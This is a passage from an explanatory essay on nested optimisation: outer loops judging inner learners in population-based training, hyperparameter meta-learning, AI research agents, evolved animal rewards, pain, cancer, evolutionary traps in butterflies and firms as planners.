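Doulazmi and colleagues found two reasons for this. The first is that the learning rate collapses. Large updates keep an agent fluctuating around the best version of its current gait. Smaller updates let it settle, so its score rises at once and other agents copy its settings. But an agent that makes tiny updates can't get from a poor gait to a better one within a million steps, so the next judgement favours fine-tuning again. If the winning line takes the lower value 20 times in a row, its learning rate falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of its starting value after only 2% of a billion-step run.

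In one run with the humanoid body, the score stopped improving after 340 million steps. The humanoid can get stuck in gaits such as running on one leg, because moving away from them sharply lowers the score before raising it.

The second reason is that the population can lose its diversity. Suppose that every round, the best eight agents replace the worst eight, one for one, and the descendants of one agent always rank highest. Their number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32, so they can take over the population in six rounds. After that, all 32 agents are refining the same gait.

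To separate the two causes, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed the settings and copied only the networks' weights. Learning rates could no longer fall, yet copying still sometimes did worse than 32 independent runs, which suggests that copying reduced diversity. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the learning rate was the problem, because copying beat independent runs when the settings were fixed but did worse when the outer loop could also tune them.

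Several obvious fixes didn't work reliably. Increasing the population to 80 helped a lot on Hopper but not enough on Walker2D. On the humanoid body, 64 agents did worse than 32. A better method of choosing new settings still fell behind random search in the long run. Bringing back the best agents from earlier in training prevented sudden losses on Hopper, but on the humanoid body the saved agents soon had much the same gait.

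### Four horizons at once

The mixed method divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight and judges the groups every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. When it judges a group, the best four agents carry on, and altered copies of the best two replace the worst two. The agents in fifth and sixth place compete with agents from other groups, and copies of higher-scoring outsiders replace them.

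An agent copied between groups always keeps its weights, but it keeps its settings only if it comes from a group with a longer horizon. If it comes from a group with a shorter horizon, it takes the settings of the best agent in its new group. Its high score may come from a learning rate that is already too low, and this rule stops that learning rate from spreading to agents with longer horizons. Similarly, a shop reviewed every four years could adopt the product range of a shop reviewed every year, but not its bonus scheme.

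The mixed method had the highest score on all five bodies at both points, so its better later results did not require worse early ones. On Walker2D it finished 36% ahead of random search. It did worse when settings were always transferred with the weights, or when the groups exchanged nothing.

The best interval varied by task. When Doulazmi and colleagues judged all 32 agents at the same interval, 50 million steps worked best on the humanoid body and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search, so selection was useful if it came late enough.

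In the ancestry of the best humanoid agent after 3 billion steps, groups with short horizons briefly raised the learning rate and then lowered it. Groups with longer horizons lowered it slowly through the middle of training, and the short-horizon groups cut it steeply at the end. That final cut makes sense because, near the end of training, a short horizon covers all the remaining time.

Doulazmi and colleagues say that the mixture will always do at least as well as its best group, but they tested only five simulated bodies and one learning algorithm, which isn't enough to establish that. The results also depend on the choice of intervals. Judging every 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps was slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D but much worse on the humanoid body.

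### Short-horizon bias

The preference for low learning rates was already known from work on gradient-based outer loops. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) called it *short-horizon bias* in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. An outer loop that tunes a learning rate may need thousands of updates, each based on its own training run, so engineers have often cut those runs to about a hundred steps and hoped the resulting learning rate would suit much longer ones.

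Wu and colleagues analysed a model in which the loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ² + σᵢ²).

Here θᵢ is the distance from the best point in direction i, hᵢ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and σᵢ² is the noise. At each step the learner sees the minimum in a slightly wrong place, cᵢ, which is random with mean zero and variance σᵢ². It moves by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − αhᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ),

where α is the learning rate.

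Take a steep direction with h = 1 and a gentle one with h = 0.01. With α = 1, the average distance in the gentle direction shrinks by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps almost nothing is left. With α = 0.1 it shrinks by 0.1% per step, and 37% is left. In the steep direction, noise keeps the learner bouncing around the minimum with a mean squared distance of

σ²α/(2 − α).

The long-run variance from bouncing is σ² for α = 1 and about 0.05σ² for α = 0.1. Cutting the learning rate removes most of the bouncing within about 20 steps, but the lost progress in the gentle direction takes hundreds of steps to show. It is therefore best to keep the learning rate high for most of the run and lower it towards the end.

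Wu and colleagues compared schedules for the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, over 250 steps on a problem with 1,000 directions. A schedule that adjusted both at every step to minimise the loss one step ahead finished with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant settings. A schedule tuned for the final loss finished with 4.25.

Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the best one. For plain gradient descent without momentum, looking one step ahead is provably optimal if all directions have the same curvature and noise. In this model, short horizons do harm only when the problem has both noise and very unequal curvature, as most neural network training does.

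In a test on handwritten digits, researchers tuned how quickly the learning rate should fall, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned over 100 steps produced a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned over 20,000. The difference in classification error was much smaller, but the network trained on the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

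### Persistent evolution strategies

An outer loop can avoid this bias by updating only after the whole run, but it then learns very slowly. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to update during the run without favouring quick gains.

Suppose the owner varies the bonus scheme a little in each shop every quarter to find out whether a higher bonus raises profit. A small increase adds 1 to profit in the quarter when it starts and takes 3 off the next quarter's. Over two quarters with the higher bonus, profit changes by 1 in the first and 1 − 3 = −2 in the second, for a total of −1. An owner who compares each quarter's profit only with that quarter's change in the bonus estimates the total as 1 + 1 = 2, which has the wrong sign.

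*Persistent evolution strategies* compare each quarter's profit with the sum of all the changes the shop has had so far. If εₜ is the random change in period t and Lₜ is the result in that period, the estimate is

g = (1/σ²) · E[Σₜ (ε₁ + … + εₜ)Lₜ],

where σ² is now the variance of the random changes. In the example, the first quarter contributes 1 and the second contributes −3 + 1, which gives the correct −1. The shops have to keep trading from quarter to quarter, because the effects of old changes persist in their stock and their customers' habits.

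Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for a slightly smoothed version of the total loss. They tuned a learning-rate schedule for 5,000 training steps, updating it every 10 or 100 steps. An ordinary evolution strategy settled on a poor schedule, while the persistent version found the right one. The persistent version also did better at training a *learned optimiser*, a small network that replaces the usual formula for changing another network's weights.

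The correction for bias can add noise, because it multiplies late results by a long sum of random changes. In a test on real text, Vicol and colleagues found that the variance first fell as they divided the run into more segments, then rose in proportion to the number of segments. In *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023) avoided this rise by giving each copy one random change and keeping it for the whole run. The variance then doesn't depend on the number of segments, although the persistent method was slightly less noisy with 10 to 100 segments. Neither method shortens the run, so if the damage appears only in the fourth year, some shops still have to trade for four years.

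Persistent evolution strategies remain in use, for example in *Celo2* (2026), but they haven't solved the problem for learned optimisers. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that a learned optimiser is usually trained on runs that start from scratch, so it gets far more training on early steps than on late ones. In their method, 80% of runs resume from a state saved at the point in an earlier run where the loss was lowest and trouble was likely to follow. On its own this made training unstable, so at first the learned optimiser is also trained to imitate a standard optimiser.

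These two changes raised the accuracy of an image classifier trained by a simple learned optimiser from 32% to 75%. A stronger learned optimiser beat the standard optimisers AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was still better at 1.3 billion. The learned optimisers had been trained only on four tiny image tasks, so these tests differed from their training in more than run length.

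### What two-timescale theory proves

When an outer loop updates during a run, the inner learner's state partly reflects old settings. *Two-timescale theory* gives conditions under which this lag stops mattering. It considers two processes that run at the same time,

θ ← θ + aₙ(g(θ, φ) + noise),

φ ← φ + bₙ(f(θ, φ) + noise),

where g and f are the directions in which the inner and outer processes move, and aₙ and bₙ are their step sizes at step n. If the outer process becomes ever slower relative to the inner one, θ approaches θ*(φ), the point where the inner learner would settle if φ stayed still. One can then analyse the outer process as though the inner learner had always finished. The standard theorem assumes that:

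- The ratio bₙ/aₙ goes to zero. For example, with aₙ = n^(−0.6) and bₙ = 1/n, it is 6% at step 1,000 and 0.4% at step 1,000,000.
- Each set of step sizes adds up to infinity, so neither process stops early, while their squares have a finite sum, so the noise dies out.
- The noise has mean zero and limited variance, given everything that has happened before.
- θ and φ stay within bounds, and small changes in them cause only small changes in g and f.
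- For every φ, the inner learner settles at a single point wherever it starts, and this point moves smoothly with φ.
- The outer process also settles at a single point when θ*(φ) takes the place of θ.

Population-based training breaks several of these conditions. A simulated human can settle into many different gaits, and copying a whole network is a jump rather than a small step. The learning-rate collapse also makes the outer loop faster relative to the learner. When selection cuts the inner learning rate to 1% of its original value, the learner needs roughly 100 times as long to settle, but the outer loop still evaluates it every million steps.

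The theorem doesn't establish whether the settled learner is any good. A manager at the sales peak counts as settled, and whether the outer process corrects the mistake depends on f. The theorem also doesn't specify how slow the outer process must be for a run of a given length.

Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, prove a different kind of result, with a bound for any number of rounds. Their outer loop chooses among M network designs. Their inner learner adjusts the connections by simple local rules, such as strengthening a connection when the units at both ends are active and a reward follows. They measure *regret*, the total loss over T rounds minus the loss of the best fixed design and weights in hindsight, and show that its expected value is at most

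CDU√T + √(T log M / 2).

D is the size of the space of possible weights, U is the upper limit on the size of an inner update, and C measures how well the inner rule tracks the true loss. If each round's loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are 100 designs, the outer loop adds at most 0.15 to the average regret after 100 rounds and at most 0.015 after 10,000.

The proof requires a finite set of designs, bounded rewards, weights and updates, and an outer loop that scores every design in every round and shifts probability towards the better ones by a fixed formula. The condition on C matters most for correcting bias. It requires that any weights that would reduce the true loss also improve the inner rule's score, by at least 1/C times that reduction. A manager who judges by sales fails this condition for every C, because raising the price of milk increases profit but lowers sales. So the bound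 covers slow or noisy learners, but not learners with the kind of bias that selection would have to correct.

In Lin and Chen's experiments, adding the inner learner to an evolutionary search improved results on three harder control tasks, but established reinforcement learning methods were still better on two of them.

### Research agents and trial runs of a few minutes

Automated research agents now make the same trade-off when they improve the training of language models. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, an AI agent edits a training program, trains a small model for at most five minutes and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training 11% faster on a larger, though still fairly small, model. This is good evidence that the set transferred to the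 larger model, but it doesn't show which changes helped.

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether discoveries from short trials survive longer training. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra searched for more efficient training programs, running up to 100 experiments per search with ten minutes of training in each. The targets included using less memory, fewer weights or less data while keeping the model's predictions good enough. Chen and colleagues then gave the discoveries to a new search that aimed for the best predictions, and trained the resulting program for an hour.

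After training on the same amount of data, the new program had a training loss of 2.544, compared with 2.675 for the original. With as much computation as the new program, the original reached 2.617. The new program's error on unseen text was 2% lower, at essentially the same model size. So ideas that were useful in ten-minute trials still helped in a run six times as long. But the new search could select, combine and modify those ideas, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have worked unchanged.

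Results can be harder to carry over across larger changes of scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image classifier over ten weeks. It produced a strong design on small image collections but only a usable one on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and some decisions made at the small scale did not carry over. This was a single run, and people changed the instructions and tools several times during it.

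The agent tried one change at a time and reverted any that didn't beat the best result so far. Safdar and Saadeldin compare this to climbing a hill by only stepping upwards. Although most trials lasted hours, the rule still discarded any change that would have helped only once the agent had made a second. An evaluation of such changes has to span several experiments, however long each one runs.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to measure how well small models predict the ranking of data mixtures for larger ones. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. It improved substantially when the small models trained with learning rates below 0.0001. A low learning rate can therefore make a trial more informative about data, even though a short trial is a bad way to choose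 the learning rate itself.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small trials cannot show whether their own results will hold at a larger scale. Larger trials are therefore needed. Testing each of Karpathy's 20 improvements for an hour would add 20 hours to a two-day search. This would catch changes that help for only five minutes, but it would not recover changes that start slowly and help later, because the agent had already discarded them. Finding those requires running some of the candidates that do badly at five minutes for longer, as the mixed method does in its long-horizon groups.

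## Natural selection as the judge of animals and their cells

Nobody chooses the horizon for a wild animal. Natural selection acts on the number of offspring an animal leaves over its whole life, while the animal learns from signals that arrive within seconds, such as the taste of food or the pain of a burn. These signals are its inner goal. Selection can change them only between generations, through the genes that produce them. It is hard to follow real animals for hundreds of generations to see how closely these signals come to match what helps them reproduce, so some researchers have simulated the process.

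### Learning with inherited goals

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a grid world with food, predators and hiding places. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that each animal in this world has two small neural networks. An evaluation network scores how good the animal's situation is, and an action network chooses its next move. Both start with inherited weights, but only the action network learns. The animal becomes more likely to repeat a move that raises the score and less likely to repeat one that lowers it.

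The animals reproduce when they have enough energy and die when they starve or a predator catches them. The program does not score them. An animal whose evaluation network rates predators highly will learn to approach them, and will probably die without passing that network on.

Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before dying out. Those with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Learning alone came a close second, and evolution alone was far behind. But they published no measure of how much the results varied, and few of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping every trial after 2,000 steps:

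| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials with survivors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Learning alone added 151 steps to the random walk, and combining it with evolution added only another 60. Animals in the learning-only group inherited nothing, so selection could not have improved their goals. The short trials gave selection little time to work, which may explain why evolution alone didn't help, but not why it did slightly worse than moving at random. The controller's design mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, learning alone reached 1,149 steps, more than learning and evolution together had reached with the networks.

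The original experiment also included much longer runs of over three million steps. Early in a run, the genes for rating food as good were nearly the same in every animal, while the genes for the starting behaviour varied. Later this reversed. By then, animals approached food from birth (an example of the Baldwin effect), so it no longer mattered much whether they also rated it as good.

In a related effect that Ackley and Littman called *shielding*, a good inborn behaviour can protect a bad inner goal from selection, because the animal survives regardless of what it would learn from that goal. Selection keeps an inner goal accurate only while survival depends on what animals learn from it. If the world changes and the inborn behaviour stops working, the animals have to learn from a goal that may have been getting worse for generations.

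### Evolved rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let only the rewards evolve. Their animals are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it. Eating adds energy, and living and moving use it up. An animal with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. Each newborn gets 40% of its parent's energy, a random brain and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function,

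reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used to move).

The newborn has to learn everything else by reinforcement learning. Both weights started close to zero and could range from −10 to 10. Five runs lasted about 10 million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations.

The food weight became positive for almost all animals in all five runs, and mostly ended above 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, much as fatigue does. In the other two it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns, which must find food before they can learn that it is rewarding, but makes experienced animals waste energy.

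A positive movement weight easily dominates the inner goal. With a weight of 1 and a force of 50, an animal collects 500 units of reward over 1,000 steps just by moving. In that time, the average animal eats about one piece of food, worth at most 10. Such an animal is rewarded mainly for moving, and it eats partly because moving leads it to food. Its population still survived for hundreds of generations. When Kanagawa and Doya moved the food supply from corner to corner, the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs.

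Selection left a more obvious mistake uncorrected. In one version, a quarter of the food supply was poisonous. The animals could tell it apart from normal food, and eating it drained about half the energy that normal food supplied. Even so, the reward for eating poison ended up positive in most runs. An animal that ate both kinds in proportion to the supply would lose between 13% and 20% of the energy it got from good food, a significant loss that the animals could evidently tolerate.

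The harshness of the world also mattered, because selection could improve the rewards only where mistakes were harmful but didn't kill every animal first. With the same food supply in a smaller area, animals lived for about 120,000 steps on average instead of 6,000, and their rewards hardly evolved because almost any reward function was good enough. But doubling the energy needed to move wiped out all ten test populations within about a million steps.

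In these worlds the best reward can also change because other animals are evolving. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evolution slowly aligns rewards with reproductive success, while changes in competitors reduce that alignment. Evolution therefore has no fixed reward function to converge on.

### Why pain is unpleasant

A neutral warning could tell an animal that it is injured, so it is not obvious why pain has to hurt. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains this by the errors people make when they plan. Suppose a brain compares plans by

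value = predicted benefit − pain.

The brain works out the first term itself and can get it badly wrong. If it could also set the second term to zero whenever a plan looked good enough, worse predictions would lead to more damage. A runner who was sure that a sprained ankle didn't matter could switch off the pain and keep running until the ankle broke.

Branwen accepts that people sometimes act despite pain. They get vaccinated, and a few have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. People can endure pain for something they want more, but they can't choose to stop pain from influencing their decisions. If the benefit never arrives, the pain continues and they eventually give up the plan.

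This control over behaviour comes in degrees. People can starve themselves to death, but they can't kill themselves by refusing to breathe. The more dangerous a mistake is and the sooner it kills, the less an animal can safely leave to its own judgement.

The argument doesn't depend on pain being a negative number. Adding the same large amount to every reward in a life of fixed length makes all of them positive without changing which plan is best. An animal could in principle feel only pleasures of different strengths, as long as injury made them weaker and the animal couldn't change that.

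### People without pain and Brand's warning devices

Pain normally keeps people from accumulating injuries. Those who can't feel it burn, cut and break parts of their bodies without noticing. Some are born without it, and others lose it when leprosy or diabetes destroys the nerves that carry it. Members of the Marsili family in Italy have a mutation that weakens pain, so they feel it only briefly. They have many scars and broken bones, but they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain.

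These people lack both the information and the unpleasantness of pain, so their injuries don't show which of the two matters. People with *pain asymbolia* are a better test, because they feel pain but don't mind it. Branwen's essay reports that they maim and kill themselves. Some patients given morphine after pain has begun likewise say that the pain is as strong as before but no longer bothers them. The reverse also occurs. After a stroke, a German patient could no longer feel heat normally on one side of the body, but when doctors heated a spot on the arm on that side, the patient became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling there.

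The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to build a substitute for pain. His team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and nothing bad happened immediately if they continued. When Brand added electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards.

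The first device gave information without unpleasantness, and the second was unpleasant but easy to turn off. Together they support Branwen's claim that pain has to be both unpleasant and out of the person's control. But these were observations of patients using prototypes, not controlled trials, and people also ignore alarms they find unreliable.

A life without pain is not always "ultimately fatal". Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with mutations that leave her feeling almost no pain, regularly burned and cut herself and delayed treatment for a damaged hip until it was nearly too late. Yet she survived into old age and had children, one of whom inherited one of the mutations. Selection against such a mutation may be much weaker in a country with hospitals than it was for most of human history.

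### Pain as an inner signal

Branwen calls the unpleasantness of pain an outer loss, the essay's name for an outer criterion. One objection is that pain is itself a product of evolution. The outer criterion is the number of offspring, which pain doesn't measure. Pain responds to heat, pressure and chemicals from damaged tissue, because ancestors whose nerves responded to these things left more descendants.

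The objection is right that pain belongs to the reward function and is one of the stand-ins for natural selection that Campbell called vicarious selectors. But the brain has less power to change pain than to change most other rewards. Pain can therefore correct a person's plans, as Branwen argues, even if it is not a true measure of anything.

Because pain is a stand-in, it can also be wrong. Many people who have lost an arm or a leg feel pain in the missing limb, where there is nothing left to protect. Some chronic pain continues for years after an injury has healed. The brain can't dismiss these false alarms, for the same reason it can't dismiss true ones. Being unable to switch pain off protects people from their own bad plans, but it also leaves them with no defence when the signal is wrong.

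Pain also fails to signal a lot of damage. Lying in one position causes bedsores without hurting much at first, and many tumours grow for years before the patient feels them.

### Selection among cells

In cancer, the inner process is itself natural selection. A body's cells divide and sometimes mutate, and a mutation that makes a cell divide faster or survive longer becomes more common among them, even though it may kill the animal.

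Selection among animals restrains this in two ways. First, almost every animal grows from a single fertilised egg, so the mutations in a lung tumour die with the animal. In the terms used for the shops, each round discards what changed inside the body. Cancers that spread between animals escape this. One passes between dogs during mating and has outlived its original host by thousands of years. Another spreads between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and it has killed most of the devils in many areas.

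Second, selection favours genes that stop tumours from growing. One of them, TP53, makes the protein p53, which can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to destroy itself. Copying DNA accurately also helps prevent tumours. A human cell copies about 6 billion letters of DNA each time it divides, so an error rate of one in a million would put about 6,000 mistakes into every new cell. Branwen argues that humans could not exist at that rate, because selection on whole people would be too weak to remove the errors.

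Selection among animals produces bodies that respond within hours, so neither mechanism requires selection to act on a tumour while it is growing. Selection works over lifetimes, which is far too slow for that.

### Peto's paradox

If every cell carried the same risk, large and long-lived animals would get far more cancer than small ones. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto noted that people do not get vastly more cancer than mice, although they have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long, a mismatch known as *Peto's paradox*.

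A simple model shows how large the gap is. Suppose a cell line has to go through k rare changes to become cancerous, each at a rate u per year. For a body with N cells, the risk by age t is then roughly

N(ut)^k,

as long as the result is small. With k = 4, living 30 times as long multiplies the risk by 30⁴, or 810,000. Having 1,000 times as many cells raises this to 810 million. To cancel it, each change would have to happen about 170 times more slowly in people than in mice. Alternatively, human cells could need more changes before they become cancerous.

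Elephants seem to be an example of the second solution. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that African elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, where humans have one. (Both figures double if one counts the copies from each parent separately.) They estimated from records of 644 captive elephants that about 5% die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people. When they exposed blood cells to radiation, about 14.6% of the elephant cells destroyed themselves, compared with 7.2% of cells from healthy people and 2.7% of cells from people who had inherited a faulty copy of TP53 and so had a very high risk of cancer.

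This fits the idea that more p53 gives more protection, but it doesn't show that the extra copies are the cause. Most of them are incomplete, and it is unclear how many do anything useful. In 2018 Juan Manuel Vazquez and colleagues described another elephant gene, LIF6, which p53 switches on and which helps kill damaged cells. Elephants may therefore be protected by the genes p53 switches on as well as by the number of TP53 copies. Bowhead whales, which are much heavier and can live for over 200 years, don't have a comparable set of extra TP53 genes, and experiments on their cells suggest that unusually accurate DNA repair protects them.

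Slower mutation also explains part of the paradox. In 2022 Alex Cagan and colleagues counted mutations in gut cells from 16 mammal species. Mouse cells gained about 796 mutations a year and human cells about 47, a rate about 17 times lower. In the simple model, other explanations must still account for a factor of about 10 for each change. Across species, lifespans differed about 30-fold, but the number of mutations at the end of life differed only about threefold.

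The paradox may also be smaller than Peto thought. In 2025 George Butler and colleagues compared 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that larger species get more cancer, though cancer rates rise far less steeply than the number of cells. Comparisons like this depend on zoo animals, which live longer than wild ones and get better medical care.

### Why protection weakens with age

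Selection for protection against cancer is strongest in animals that still have most of their offspring ahead of them. Suppose a species produces one offspring a year from age 10 to 49, and accidents and predators kill 5% of adults every year. An animal that reaches 10 can then expect about 17 offspring. A gene that kills all its carriers at 20 reduces that number by 54%. A gene that kills at 40 reduces it by only 10%, because most carriers would already have died of something else and the others have only ten breeding seasons left. Selection does not act against a gene that kills at 50, unless older animals help their relatives to survive.

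In reality, a gene raises the risk of cancer rather than making it certain, so the differences in offspring are smaller still. Selection may even favour a gene that causes cancer late in life if it helps the animal to grow or breed earlier. Wild mice rarely live more than about a year, and many laboratory mice that live for two or three years develop tumours. Elephants can still breed in their fifties, so selection for protection against cancer late in life should be much stronger in them.

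Selection among animals, the outer loop, favours health and long life only insofar as they add descendants. As the bodies of old animals show, it stops restraining selection among cells once a longer life no longer adds any.

### When a reliable cue stops working

An animal's rewards and preferences can also fail while it is young, because they suit the world in which they evolved. In an *evolutionary trap*, a cue that used to lead animals to something good now leads them to something harmful, usually because people have changed the environment. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) gives several examples. Australian monitor lizards eat poisonous cane toads, which people introduced, and lizard populations have crashed. Bees prefer crops grown from seed treated with certain insecticides.

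In such cases, selection shaped the preference before the change and has not yet corrected it. Singer and Parmesan found a stranger case, in which selection itself led a population into the trap.

Edith's checkerspot is a butterfly that lives in western North America and has one generation a year. At Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, it traditionally laid its eggs on *Collinsia*, a small plant that dries up early in the season. Many caterpillars starved as a result. Cattle ranching had brought in a European plantain, which stays green for longer. The caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on it, but in every test during the 1980s more groups of them survived:

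| Year | Groups surviving on *Collinsia* | Groups surviving on plantain |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 33% | 70% |
| 1982 | 17% | 55% |
| 1985 | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | 29% | 80% |

(The 1985 tests followed caterpillars for ten days after hatching. The others ran from egg-laying until the caterpillars' second stage.)

The females' choice of plant was strongly heritable (an estimated 0.9), so selection could act on it quickly. About 7% of tested females preferred plantain in 1982, about half did by 1990, and all of them did in 2005 and 2007. In 2007 every caterpillar the researchers found was on plantain.

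In 2005 the owner died, the new owners removed the cattle, and the grass grew. By March 2007, grass surrounded 96% of the plantains. These caterpillars need warmth, and the places where eggs would lie were 13.4°C warmer than the air on exposed plantains but only 6.0°C warmer on those surrounded by grass. Searches in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 found no butterflies.

Singer and Parmesan infer the cause from these temperatures and from similar extinctions of other butterflies, since nobody could repeat the event as an experiment. *Collinsia* grew in drier ground nearby, where the grass hardly spread, so butterflies still using that plant would probably have survived. The danger also passed quickly, and by 2008 grass surrounded only 19% of the plantains.

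Selection favoured the better host plant every year, because more offspring survived on plantain for as long as the cattle were there. The butterflies had taken at least 23 generations to give up *Collinsia*, and they had only one or two in which to go back. By then no females preferred it, so there was no variation in preference for selection to act on. The population had done well each year but had become more fragile as it lost that variation.

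Staying with *Collinsia* alone would not have been safe either. After a severe frost in January 1988, the few survivors were in a small sheltered area where *Collinsia* didn't grow. Using both plants would have protected the population against both disasters, but in most years a female that laid her eggs on *Collinsia* would have had fewer surviving offspring.

### How populations get out

Butterflies returned to Schneider's Meadow in 2013 or 2014. A search in 2014 found nine groups of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. The nearest known population was 37.7 kilometres away, and these butterflies seldom travel far. A fire there in 2012 had made *Collinsia* grow larger and last longer, and butterfly numbers had risen sharply. The meadow's original population almost certainly did not recover. Selection corrected that population's mistake in the way Branwen describes, by replacing a failed lineage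 with another, and this was possible only because a separate population had never taken up plantain.

Some populations do escape, usually because they have something else to eat. Singer and Parmesan note that several other insects lay eggs on introduced plants that harm their young, but have avoided extinction because they still use their old plants too. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes another checkerspot population, which took up *Collinsia* in forest clearings although it was poorly adapted to the plant in six ways. When the vegetation changed again, the butterflies abandoned *Collinsia*, while *Pedicularis*, another host plant, still supported them. Singer and Parmesan calculate, however, that *Collinsia* could still have given them the most offspring if they had adapted to it properly.

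Australia's red-bellied black snakes adapted to poisonous cane toads through natural selection. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that snakes from areas with the toads were less willing to eat them, and more resistant to their poison, than snakes from areas without. In the laboratory they could not teach snakes to avoid toads, and small doses of the poison did not build up resistance, so learning and acquired tolerance probably don't explain the difference. People brought the toads to Australia in 1935, so the snakes changed in fewer than 23 generations. Enough snakes must have been reluctant or resistant from the start for the population to survive in the meantime.

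The butterflies at Schneider's Meadow evolved about as fast as the snakes. But toads remained a danger for decades, so selection kept pushing the snakes in the same direction, whereas the grass did its damage within two or three years. Edith's checkerspot changes its diet unusually quickly, but people can change a meadow faster. *A poison'd chalice tale* reports six independent changes of host plant in 50 years of observation.

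A rare subspecies, Taylor's checkerspot, is now in a similar position. Severns and Stone (2016), in *Pathogen invasion triggers an evolutionary trap for an endangered checkerspot butterfly*, found that 80% of its remaining populations depend on the same European plantain, and that a fungal disease new to North America is widespread on it. In Oregon the butterflies can't return to their original host plants, because those plants have disappeared.

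## Bankruptcy and profit as judges of firms and traders

A firm can change course much faster than a butterfly population because its managers can plan. A supermarket's managers forecast next week's sales, order stock and send out drivers, and employees follow their instructions. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why economies that rely on prices contain so much planning of this kind. If competitive markets are good at allocating work and materials, a supermarket could instead consist of independent people who bid for every shift and delivery.

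The economist Herbert Simon illustrated the puzzle in 1991 with an imaginary visitor from Mars, whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the landscape is green, so the visitor is surprised to hear people call it a market economy. Shalizi (2012) quotes the passage at length in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*.

Coase argued that firms exist because markets cost money to use, since buyers have to find prices and negotiate and enforce contracts. A firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that a market can only compare the offers people bring to it. Somebody still has to work out what to make and how, and that mostly happens inside firms. On this reading, a firm's planning is the inner learner, and its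 goals are internal measures such as the number of daily users. The outer criterion is profit, and the outer loop removes firms that run out of money and lets profitable ones expand.

The two answers are compatible. Coase explains why a firm does some things itself and buys others. The nested reading explains what stops a firm that pursues the wrong internal measures, but it doesn't predict firm size.

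### Why a firm is easier to plan than a country

If planning works inside a supermarket chain, it might also work for a whole economy. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming partly for this purpose. It finds the quantities that maximise a weighted sum of outputs without using more labour, machines or materials than exist. For n quantities and m constraints, the best guaranteed running time that Shalizi cites is proportional to

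(m + n)^(3/2) · n² · log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, a problem with 1,000 times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012, good commercial software could solve an optimisation problem with that many quantities in a few minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a central plan has to treat coats in different cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities. Even if the smaller problem took only one second, the larger one would take about 1,000 years.

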